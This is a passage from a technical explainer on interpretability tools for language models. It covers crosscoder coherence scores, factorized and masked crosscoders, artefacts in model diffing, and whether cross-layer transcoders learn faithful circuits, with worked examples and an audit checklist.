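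The model's learned weights give independent evidence, since they barely mix the streams after the early layers. When Alimaskina and colleagues removed the mixing from five of every six layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) improved slightly, from 26.2 to 25.9. Each stream therefore keeps its identity from layer to layer, much as the skip connection keeps the coordinates of an ordinary residual stream fixed.

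The researchers suspect that one stream takes over because all four begin as identical copies, so a small early advantage can grow with depth. Giving each stream its own learned scaling at the start made the streams' norms more even and lowered perplexity to 25.7.

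## Checking that a crosscoder feature depends on several layers

The encoder determines how strongly a crosscoder latent activates, and it may rely almost entirely on one layer even when the latent has a decoder vector at every layer. Such a latent still looks like a feature that lasts through the network. Barez and colleagues present crosscoders in this way, as a tool for distinguishing features that persist from features that later layers modify.

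### Why the decoder vectors can mislead

The reconstruction loss is a sum of separate errors, one for each layer. For given strengths $z$, fitting each layer's decoder is therefore a separate regression, and nothing in the loss rewards a latent for having the same meaning at two layers. If we ignore the other latents and any sparsity penalty, the best decoder vector for a latent at layer $\ell$ is

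$$d^\ell=\frac{\text{Cov}(z,h_\ell)}{\text{Var}(z)}.$$

A latent's decoder vector at a layer is zero only if the latent's strength is uncorrelated with everything in the residual stream at that layer. Suppose a latent reads only layer 8 and is active on digits. The stream at layer 15 also differs between digits and other tokens, so the latent gets a nonzero decoder vector there too, but that vector might represent something else, such as the number's role in a date. Long decoder vectors at many layers show that the latent's strength predicts something about each of those layers, but the feature itself may be present in only some of them.

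### Two coherence scores

In May 2026, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues proposed two scores for this problem in *fmxcoders*. Norm coherence summarizes the decoder. For latent $i$ it is the sum of the decoder norms divided by the largest one:

$$c_i^{\text{norm}}=\frac{\sum_\ell\|d_i^\ell\|}{\max_\ell\|d_i^\ell\|}.$$

Functional coherence summarizes the encoder. One sets layer $\ell$'s activations to zero in the crosscoder's input, leaves the other layers as they were, and measures the relative change in the latent's strength:

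$$S_i^\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i(h)-z_i(h\text{ with layer }\ell\text{ zeroed})}{z_i(h)+\epsilon}\right|\right],\qquad c_i^{\text{func}}=\frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Both scores range from 1, when everything is concentrated in one layer, to the number of layers, when all layers count equally. Here is an imaginary latent in a four-layer crosscoder:

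| Layer | Decoder norm | Change in strength when the layer is zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Coherence | $3.6/1.0=3.6$ | $1.1/0.9\approx1.2$ |

By its decoder norms, the latent belongs to all four layers almost equally. By its activation, it is a layer 1 latent.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. If every layer's contribution to the strength is positive, and the latent has no bias or cutoff, zeroing a layer removes the share it supplied. The shares add up to 1, so functional coherence is 1 divided by the largest share. A score of 2 means one layer supplies half of the strength. The other half could come from a single layer or from seven layers supplying about 7% each, so a score of 2 doesn't necessarily mean the latent depends on two layers.

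### Standard crosscoders score high on one and low on the other

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight consecutive middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and used BatchTopK, which kept the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, an average of 64 per token. They plot scores only for Pythia-410M, where norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2.

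The lack of a penalty on decoder norms may partly explain the high norm coherence, as in Delisle and Tan's top-k crosscoders. The low functional coherence is more informative, because neither BatchTopK nor the usual penalty discourages the encoder from reading several layers.

The researchers also tested how well single latents could identify a text's category in six classification tasks, such as recognizing its language or the profession in a biography. For each task, they chose the latent that did best on training data and computed its F1 score on other data. The table gives average F1 scores in percent. The last two columns are for fmxcoders, the researchers' modified crosscoders.

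| Model | Single-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders did slightly better than SAEs on GPT-2 small, but 14 to 18 points worse on the other models. Their reconstruction errors were larger in all four models, from about 20% larger in GPT-2 small to about twice as large in Gemma-2-2B. Some of this is unsurprising, because a crosscoder has to describe eight layers with one set of active latents. But the factorized crosscoders had the same number of active latents and much smaller errors, so the limit on active latents can't be the whole explanation.

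### Sharing weights and hiding layers

The first change in an fmxcoder is to build the weights for all layers from shared parts. A standard crosscoder has an independent weight for every combination of stream coordinate $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$. An fmxcoder instead gives each coordinate, each latent and each layer a small matrix, and computes the weight from their product:

$$E_{j,i,\ell}=\text{Tr}\big(A_jB_iC_\ell\big).$$

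The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For Gemma-2-2B, $A_j$ is 12 by 545, $B_i$ is 545 by 32 and $C_\ell$ is 32 by 12. The encoder and decoder each have their own matrices. With these sizes, there are about as many parameters in total as in a standard crosscoder, but the weights are no longer independent, because adjusting $B_i$ changes latent $i$'s weights at every layer together.

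The other change is random layer masking. During training, each layer's activations have a 5% chance of being replaced by zeros on each token, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer ($1-0.95^8\approx0.34$). A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked, while a latent that reads several can still detect its feature.

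Factorization alone left functional coherence near 2, and masking a standard crosscoder didn't raise it. Combining the two roughly doubled it to about 4. Demou and colleagues suggest that masking in a standard crosscoder only adjusts weights at layers a latent already uses, whereas shared weights let those adjustments spread to other layers.

Factorization produced the improvements in reconstruction and classification. It reduced the reconstruction error by about 30 to 50%, to a level equal to or below that of the SAEs in every model except Gemma-2-2B, where the error was still 28% larger. Adding masking barely changed the error but lowered the average F1 score by 5 to 9 points. In further tests on Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability to 10% lowered the score by up to 14 points.

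Masking trains latents to keep working when a layer is set to zero, and functional coherence measures how they respond to the same change. The doubled score therefore confirms that training had its intended effect, but it isn't independent evidence that the latents represent longer-lasting features.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether each latent's strongest tokens shared a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as being digits or closing brackets. By this classification, the standard crosscoders had 128 to 405 latents with a shared meaning, and the masked fmxcoders had 1,195 to 3,319. In the Gemma fmxcoder, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, and a digit detector scored 1.0.

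These examples come from the two ends of the range, so they don't show how closely meaning and functional coherence are related overall. The counts also don't include fmxcoders without masking, so factorization alone could explain the increase. A digit detector may need only one layer, since the token itself shows whether it is a digit.

Zeng and colleagues found no such weakness when GPT-4o rated how consistent each latent's activations were. Their crosscoder averaged 4.16 out of 5, and a top-k SAE averaged 4.15. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a latent that detects digits is perfectly consistent in what activates it.

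The evidence for fmxcoders has other limits. The main results come from one training run per model and crosscoder type, so they don't show how much scores vary between seeds. They cover only eight middle layers, one dictionary size and one way of enforcing sparsity. GPT-4o-mini sometimes fails to distinguish a shared grammatical role from a shared meaning.

### Does a low score mean that a latent is broken?

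The fmxcoders without masking were the best classifiers in these experiments, even though their functional coherence was about as low as that of standard crosscoders. So low functional coherence doesn't by itself make latents poor detectors.

Each latent in a weakly causal crosscoder reads only one layer by design, so its functional coherence is 1 no matter how many layers its feature persists across. The score is therefore useful only for crosscoders whose latents could have read several layers.

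An encoder gains little from reading a persistent feature at more than one layer. Suppose two layers carry the same feature, each with an equal amount of interference from other features. Averaging the two readings multiplies the variance of the interference by $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the interference at the two layers. The skip connection carries most of the stream forward, so $\rho$ should be high for neighbouring layers. If $\rho$ is 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. The features that change least across layers may therefore be the ones for which reading a single layer is enough.

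Zeroing a layer can also overstate how many layers a feature depends on, because a real residual stream is never zero and a standard crosscoder isn't trained on zeros. Suppose layer 1 contributes 5 to a latent's encoder sum on every token and another 3 when a feature is present, while layer 2 always contributes 5. With a bias of −10, the latent's strength is $8+5-10=3$ when the feature is present. Zeroing either layer makes the sum negative and switches the latent off, so functional coherence is 2, even though layer 2 carries no information about the feature. Replacing layer 2 with its average activation would change nothing and give the correct score of 1.

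The distortion can also go the other way. If a layer's constant contribution is large and negative, zeroing it can multiply the latent's strength, which makes that layer dominate the score.

A high score doesn't guarantee persistence either. A latent that adds its reading of layer 10 and subtracts its reading of layer 9 depends on both layers but detects a change between them. The score also averages over tokens, so a latent that depends only on layer 3 in half of its texts and only on layer 9 in the other half would score 2, even though it never depends on both layers in the same text.

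Standard crosscoders looked better in other experiments. When Kaneko and colleagues steered sentiment and truthfulness, standard crosscoders had a larger effect than ordinary SAEs on both tasks in all eight models. In GPT-2 Large, for example, they shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.178, compared with 0.146 for SAEs.

The two studies may have reached different conclusions partly because Kaneko and colleagues steered with a weighted combination of many latents, while Demou and colleagues classified texts with only one. A crosscoder that spreads a concept over several latents would do worse on the single-latent test. The crosscoders also differed in size and training, so this explanation remains untested.

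### How latents interact inside the model

Functional coherence describes how a crosscoder detects a feature, not what the model does with the feature between one layer and the next. An MLP neuron adds up contributions from many latents before applying its nonlinearity, so the effect of one latent can depend on the others.

Suppose three latents contribute 3, −2 and −2 to a neuron's input. The total is −1, so a ReLU neuron outputs 0, although the largest contribution alone would give an output of 3. Even if all three latents persisted perfectly across layers, listing them wouldn't explain this neuron's output.

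*Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) measures this effect. The researchers started from the idea that understanding a model should make it possible to write a short proof that the model performs well. They showed how one could, in principle, build such a proof from a crosscoder, and one of the error terms comes from latents that share neurons. Let $i$ be the latent that contributes most to neuron $k$ on a given token. The interaction with another latent $j$ is

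$$I_k(i,j)=\frac{\|w^{\text{out}}_k\|}{N}\,\big|z_j\,(w^{\text{in}}_k\cdot d_j)\big|,$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_k$ and $w^{\text{out}}_k$ are the neuron's input and output weights, $d_j$ is the latent's decoder vector just before the MLP, and $N$ adjusts for the size of the residual stream at that layer. The interaction is large if latent $j$ contributes a lot to a neuron that writes strongly to the stream.

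Penalizing all but the largest contribution at each neuron reduces these interactions. In the story model, the penalty raised the largest latent's share of the total from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising the share to 80% increased the error by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by about 25%. GPT-4o's descriptions of the latents remained about as accurate.

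The effect on the model's predictions was larger than one would expect from these errors. With the penalty that gave a share of 80%, the full set of latents recovered only half as much of the second MLP's performance as it had without a penalty. A weaker penalty produced the improvement from 10% to 63% in how much performance remains with only the largest latent at each neuron.

To check that the penalty doesn't simply hide interactions, the researchers applied it to a small transformer that adds numbers modulo a fixed number. Earlier work had shown that each of its neurons combines at least a sine and a cosine. Once the largest latent's share passed 60%, the reconstruction error rose sharply, as expected if the neurons depend on both components.

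The interaction measure covers only MLPs, not attention or normalization. The tests of how much performance remains used a very small model, although the trade-off between a larger share and a larger error looked similar in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The remaining errors are too large for the proofs to guarantee anything useful about a whole model.

### Artefacts found when comparing two models

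Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models, such as a base model and its chat version. Each latent then has one decoder vector per model instead of one per layer. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the latent seems to represent something that chat training introduced. Researchers use the same reasoning when they conclude that a feature is absent from a layer because its decoder norm there is close to zero.

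Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that decoder norms often fail to show whether a model has a feature when training penalizes the sum of those norms. One cause, which they call complete shrinkage, is that the penalty reduces each contribution by $\lambda/2$, as in SAEs, and sets any smaller contribution to zero. With $\lambda=2$, true contributions of 10 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model become 9 and 0, so a feature that is weak in the base model looks absent from it.

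The other cause is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different latents in each model. A single latent with norm 1 in both models incurs a penalty of $2\lambda z$. Two latents that activate together, one for each model, incur the same total, $\lambda z+\lambda z$, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared latent. BatchTopK does, because the pair counts as two active latents instead of one.

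To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a latent that seems specific to the chat model and find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\|\beta\,z(x)\,d^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2.$$

They then divide by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Fitting the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error separately shows which problem occurred, because decoupled latents appear in the reconstruction and shrunken ones appear in the error.

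In Gemma 2 2B, the penalized crosscoder had 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model. Most of them failed this test, while most of the corresponding latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Some of the layer-specific latents that Delisle and Tan found with a summed penalty could likewise be artefacts. The test needs adapting for layers, though, because a feature's direction can change between them, and a low $\beta$ for the old direction at a new layer might only reflect that change.

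BatchTopK can cause the opposite error. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders almost never produce a latent with a norm of exactly zero in one model. It addresses this by reserving some latents for each model and fixing their decoder weights for the other model at zero.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that crosscoders rarely assign a latent to small changes from narrow fine-tuning, even with BatchTopK, because these changes add little to the reconstruction error. Their version reserves 80% of its latents for differences between the original and fine-tuned models, and adds a loss term for predicting the difference in their activations. In ten fine-tuned models, it found latents that could induce or suppress the trained behaviour. A crosscoder trained on several layers may similarly miss a weak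 feature that exists at only one of them, which would make features seem to persist across layers more than they do.

A latent's decoder vectors can also have similar norms but point in opposite directions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs on each token. Some latents with similar norms in both models had decoder vectors with a cosine near −1. This reversal may mean little between separately trained models, because they have no common coordinates. Within a single model, it would mean that a layer had reversed the feature's direction, but norm coherence would still be high.

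### An audit checklist

Before concluding that a crosscoder latent represents a feature spanning several layers, a researcher can run these checks:

1. **Check the dictionary.** Measure the reconstruction error at each layer and count the latents that are never active. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, only 8.8% of the crosscoder's 16,384 latents were active at least once in the evaluation text.
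2. **Measure dependence on each layer.** Replace one layer's activations with their average, and separately with activations from an unrelated token. Use only tokens on which the latent was originally active, because dividing by a strength of zero makes the score meaningless. Keep the effect of each layer as well as the overall score.
3. **Look for redundant information.** Train a linear readout at each layer to predict the latent's strength. If it succeeds at layers the encoder ignores, the information is there and the encoder may simply not need it. If it fails where the decoder norm is large, the decoder vector probably reflects a loose correlation.
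4. **Compare meanings.** Rank texts by each layer's own contribution to the encoder sum, and read the top texts for each layer separately. A latent that combines "spider" at one layer with "eight legs" at another should produce different lists.
5. **Change the training.** Look for the latent in crosscoders with other seeds, and in both penalized and top-k versions. The two kinds of sparsity tend to make opposite errors about which layers a feature belongs to, so a result that holds in both is more convincing.
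6. **Intervene in the model.** Remove the latent's contribution from the residual stream at one layer at a time, let the model continue, and compare the effects on its output. Zeroing part of the crosscoder's input never changes the model, so only this check tests whether the feature has the same effect at each layer.

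## Tracing computation with features that skip layers

A crosscoder describes what the residual stream contains at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) describes what the MLPs do. Each CLT latent reads the stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Suppose a latent for Copenhagen reads at layer 3 and has a decoder vector for layer 10. In a crosscoder, a vector at layer 10 would only mean that the stream there tends to contain this vector when the latent is active. In a CLT, it means that the latent's activity at layer 3 causes layer 10's MLP to write this vector.

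As the residual stream's norm grows, a vector that no layer touches becomes harder to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models keep old information readable by amplifying it in many layers, so MLPs write the same feature repeatedly. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every round of amplification needs its own latent, whereas a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent all of them with one.

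### From transcoder to replacement model

Let $x_\ell$ be the stream that layer $\ell$'s MLP reads and $y_\ell$ the MLP's output. The CLT computes the strengths $a_\ell$ of the latents at each layer, then predicts each output from the latents at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$a_\ell=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_e^\ell x_\ell\big),\qquad \hat y_\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}W_d^{k\to\ell}a_k.$$

Training minimizes

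$$\sum_\ell\|y_\ell-\hat y_\ell\|^2+\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\|d_{\ell,i}\|\,a_{\ell,i}\big),$$

where $d_{\ell,i}$ is one long vector made by joining all of latent $i$'s decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active latents.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then built a replacement model by substituting the CLT's predictions for the original model's MLP outputs. Errors accumulate because each encoder after the first reads a stream that earlier predictions have altered. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest CLT gave the same top prediction as the original on about 50% of prompts.

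That figure comes from fairly hard prompts, since the researchers excluded trivial cases by keeping only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Agreement can be far higher on easier text. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own task prompts. The two figures don't show that one transcoder is better than the other.

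### Why the version with error terms always matches

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which adds the CLT's error at each layer and token back in as a constant:

$$\hat y_\ell+(y_\ell-\hat y_\ell)=y_\ell.$$

They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their values from the original run. Every MLP output now matches the original run exactly, so the final prediction does too.

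Even a useless CLT would give a perfect match. If none of its latents were active, the error terms would supply every MLP output in full. The local model and the original can differ only when someone changes something. Suppose an MLP computes $3x$ and the CLT has learned $2x$. At $x=1$ the error is 1. The local model keeps that error fixed and computes $2x+1$, so both give 3. At $x=2$ the MLP gives 6 and the local model gives 5.

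### Reading an attribution graph

With attention and normalization frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds. One latent's direct effect on another is then a product of known vectors and matrices. An attribution graph displays these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from latent $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to latent $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ has weight

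$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}(d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_{\ell\to t}\,e_t.$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ contributes to layer $\ell$'s MLP output, $e_t$ is the encoder direction of $t$, and $J_{\ell\to t}$ carries a vector from that output to the input of $t$ through the skip connections and frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its activation before the threshold. If $s$ has strength 2 and writes at two layers, with products of 0.5 and 0.25, the edge has weight $2\times0.75=1.5$. The graph doesn't show how much each layer contributed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the version for per-layer transcoders, where the sum has a single term because a latent writes only to its own layer's MLP output.

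Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%, and group latents with similar roles by hand. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball", the graph has two main paths. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to latents that promote sports in general, and the other from latents for Michael Jordan to latents for basketball. Suppressing either the sport group or the Jordan group in the original model strongly reduced the model's score for "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other group. This supports the interpretation that the two paths run in parallel, as they do in the graph.

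Freezing attention leaves a large gap because the graph includes the information that attention moves between tokens, but not why attention moves it from those particular tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks "(B) 1945" as the end of World War II, the graph traces "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

### What a shorter path can hide

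Ameisen and colleagues give example graphs for the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The average path from input to output is 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Much of the difference comes from amplification. The per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the CLT reduces to latents at layer 1.

In the same per-layer graph, however, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents then keep reinforcing each other. None of this is visible with the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model works this way too, the CLT misrepresents it. Lindsey and colleagues had warned of this risk in 2024.

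### A two-step circuit rewritten as one-step circuits

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that training pushes CLTs towards this kind of error. They built a small network by hand so that they would know its real mechanism. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

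$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ equals 1; otherwise, both are 0. $g$ and $h$ work the same way for $c$ and $d$. The second MLP has one neuron, $i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which equals 1 only if both XORs are true. Each value has its own dimension of the residual stream.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both MLPs perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. In the run they describe in detail, the CLT used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the second MLP's output directly. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both MLPs perfectly, but the one at the second layer read $e$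 to $h$, as the real neuron does.

A shortcut of this kind is easy to write down. The feature $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ equals 1 for the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and 0 for the other 15. Three more features with different signs complete the table. On the 16 training inputs, nobody could tell this table from the real circuit by looking at outputs, but the two respond differently to changes:

| Input $(a,b,c,d)$ | $e+f$ | $g+h$ | Real output | Lookup table |
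|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,-1,1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$, with $e$ to $h$ erased before the second MLP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $(2,-1,1,1)$, outside the training data | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A graph drawn from the CLT has arrows from the inputs to $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and separate arrows from the inputs to $i$. It lacks the arrows from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to $i$, which are the ones that matter in the real network.

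### How the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

A shallow network usually needs more features than a deep one, since it has to list cases that the deep one builds from parts. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many latents are active at once, so a long list of cases adds little to it if only a few apply to each input. Letting an active latent write to more layers also adds very little to the penalty.

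For a latent with $c\,a=2$ and decoder vectors of length 1, writing to one layer incurs a sparsity penalty of $\tanh(2)\approx0.964$. A second decoder vector raises the joint length to $\sqrt2$ and the penalty to $\tanh(2.83)\approx0.993$, an increase of 0.029. Activating another latent at the later layer instead would add 0.964, about 33 times as much. A top-k CLT does not penalize the extra decoder vector.

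Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders, instead of taking their joint length. One commenter in the online discussion of the work had already tried this with CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how unevenly the active latents were spread over layers. The tanh may explain why. With summed lengths, the second decoder vector in the example still raises the penalty by only 0.035, to $\tanh(4)\approx0.999$. Removing the incentive probably requires a penalty that doesn't level off, or a limit on how many layers a latent can write to.

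### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs move computation into early latents, more latents should be active in early layers. In CLTs that Lange and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly in the same way had similar numbers in all layers. In graphs for a few dozen prompts on Gemma-2-2B, latents in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the CLT's positive contributions to the top prediction, while contributions in the per-layer graphs built up steadily across layers.

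I would expect some of this shift even from a faithful CLT, which assigns a persistent feature to the layer where it first appears.

 The Gemma transcoders also came from different groups with different training, so the comparison mixes two effects.

Lange and colleagues' most concrete case is the MIT software licence, where Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph has one group of latents that promotes forms of "sell" and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb latents also respond outside the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb latents in the CLT, whose graph runs almost straight from the first two layers to the output. The CLT graph therefore suggests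 pure memorization, whereas the per-layer graph suggests general grammar plus a little memorization.

Nobody knows which is right. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model might really use a lookup table and that the intermediate step might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. A commenter thought the case showed only that this CLT had missed a feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the training loss makes such omissions systematic, and that they were working on more cases. The toy model proves the shortcut can happen, and the penalty gives a reason for it, but how often it happens in language models is unknown.

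### Memorized data and the Jacobian check

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random sparse inputs, the transcoder recovered these two features for each coordinate. Olah then repeated one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, in the training data. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that detects $p$ and outputs $p$. Across many settings, such latents formed when the product of repetition and sparsity pressure was high enough.

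With suitable constants, the extra latent contributes $p\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$. At $p$, this gives the correct output with one active latent instead of three. But if $x_1$ drops to 0.9, the real layer outputs $(0.9,1,1)$ in the first three coordinates, while the latent gives $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$. The transcoder has memorized $p$, which the real layer processes in the same way as any other input.

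The error shows up in the derivatives. At $p$, the Jacobians for the first three coordinates are

$$J_{\text{MLP}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah proposes penalizing the squared difference $\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$, which is 6 here. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take a great deal of compute. But if $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\|J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|^2$ equals this penalty, and each sample takes little compute. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing latent, although some other latents stayed slightly distorted.

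A transcoder could spuriously match the real Jacobian by using barely active latents with large weights, which change the derivative but hardly affect the output. Olah also doesn't want a perfect match, because neurons that take part in several features add small, irrelevant terms to the real Jacobian.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied the check to trained per-layer transcoders. On Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Latents that closely copy a single MLP neuron accounted for almost all of this similarity, and the remaining latents alone reached about 0.05. In two public CLTs, latents that wrote more to later layers resembled individual neurons less, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections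 are unfaithful. But a feature that several layers build together might not resemble a single neuron either.

Another problem with checking a CLT one layer at a time is that the check would penalize harmless amplification as well as shortcuts. When an early latent supplies part of a later MLP's output, that part doesn't depend on the later MLP's own input, so its derivative with respect to that input is zero. A real MLP always computes from its own input, even when it only amplifies a feature.

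### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders side by side

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its 12-layer image transformer splits a picture into patches and adds a summary token, whose final vector determines the classification. The accuracy figures below were measured with every MLP replaced at every token.

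| Measure | Original | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length, example graph from Ameisen and colleagues | – | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Replacement score, example graph from the same study | – | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 images | 61.7% | 53.9% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy on COCO images | 43.1% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-100 images | 80.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the input tokens entirely through latents, without starting at an error term. CLTs score much higher and give shorter paths, but they were slightly worse substitutes for the image model. Both kinds kept almost all of the model's accuracy when they replaced only the last five layers or only the summary token's MLP outputs.

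Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured which layers' latents supplied each MLP output. Most of the output for patches came from latents at the same layer, so few layers were skipped, while the output for the summary token came mostly from many earlier layers. Removing the largest single-layer contribution to the final MLP output lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.5% to 74.9%, and keeping only the four largest contributions left accuracy unchanged. These ablations confirm which parts of the CLT's sum matter for the answer, but they don't test whether the original model computed those parts at those layers.

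*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the way CLTs divide their active latents between layers. It ranks the latents from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B together and keeps the 360 with the highest scores on each token. The main baseline, also a CLT, keeps exactly ten latents at every layer. Ranking across layers lowered the unexplained variance from 27.6% to 27.1% and raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. A JumpReLU CLT left 32.2% unexplained despite having 452 active latents.

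The shared budget went mostly to the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct. Layer 16 received 14.4 latents on average and the last layer 0.9. The JumpReLU CLT also peaked at layer 16, so the extreme concentration in the first layer of GPT-2 isn't universal. Early layers still received more latents than their low error would suggest, which Zhuo and colleagues connect to the argument that extra decoder vectors use little of the budget.

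Better replacement scores don't refute that argument, because the shortcut in the Boolean network leaves no reconstruction error and would get a perfect score of 1. Cross-Layer TopK may also favour shortcuts, because it ranks latents by their strength multiplied by the joint length of their decoder vectors. In this ranking, a latent that writes equally to nine layers scores three times as high as one of the same strength that writes to a single layer.

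Dictionary size affects both kinds of graph. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders on a four-layer language model and found that the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, mostly because features split. Their own method breaks up the model's weights instead of imitating its MLPs, and it used 6,500 to 7,000 components regardless of how many were available. It also requires that the components it marks as unimportant can be removed in any combination, which tests mechanism directly. The method passes this test only partly, because a determined search for harmful combinations still broke the model's predictions.

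### Testing a graph before relying on it

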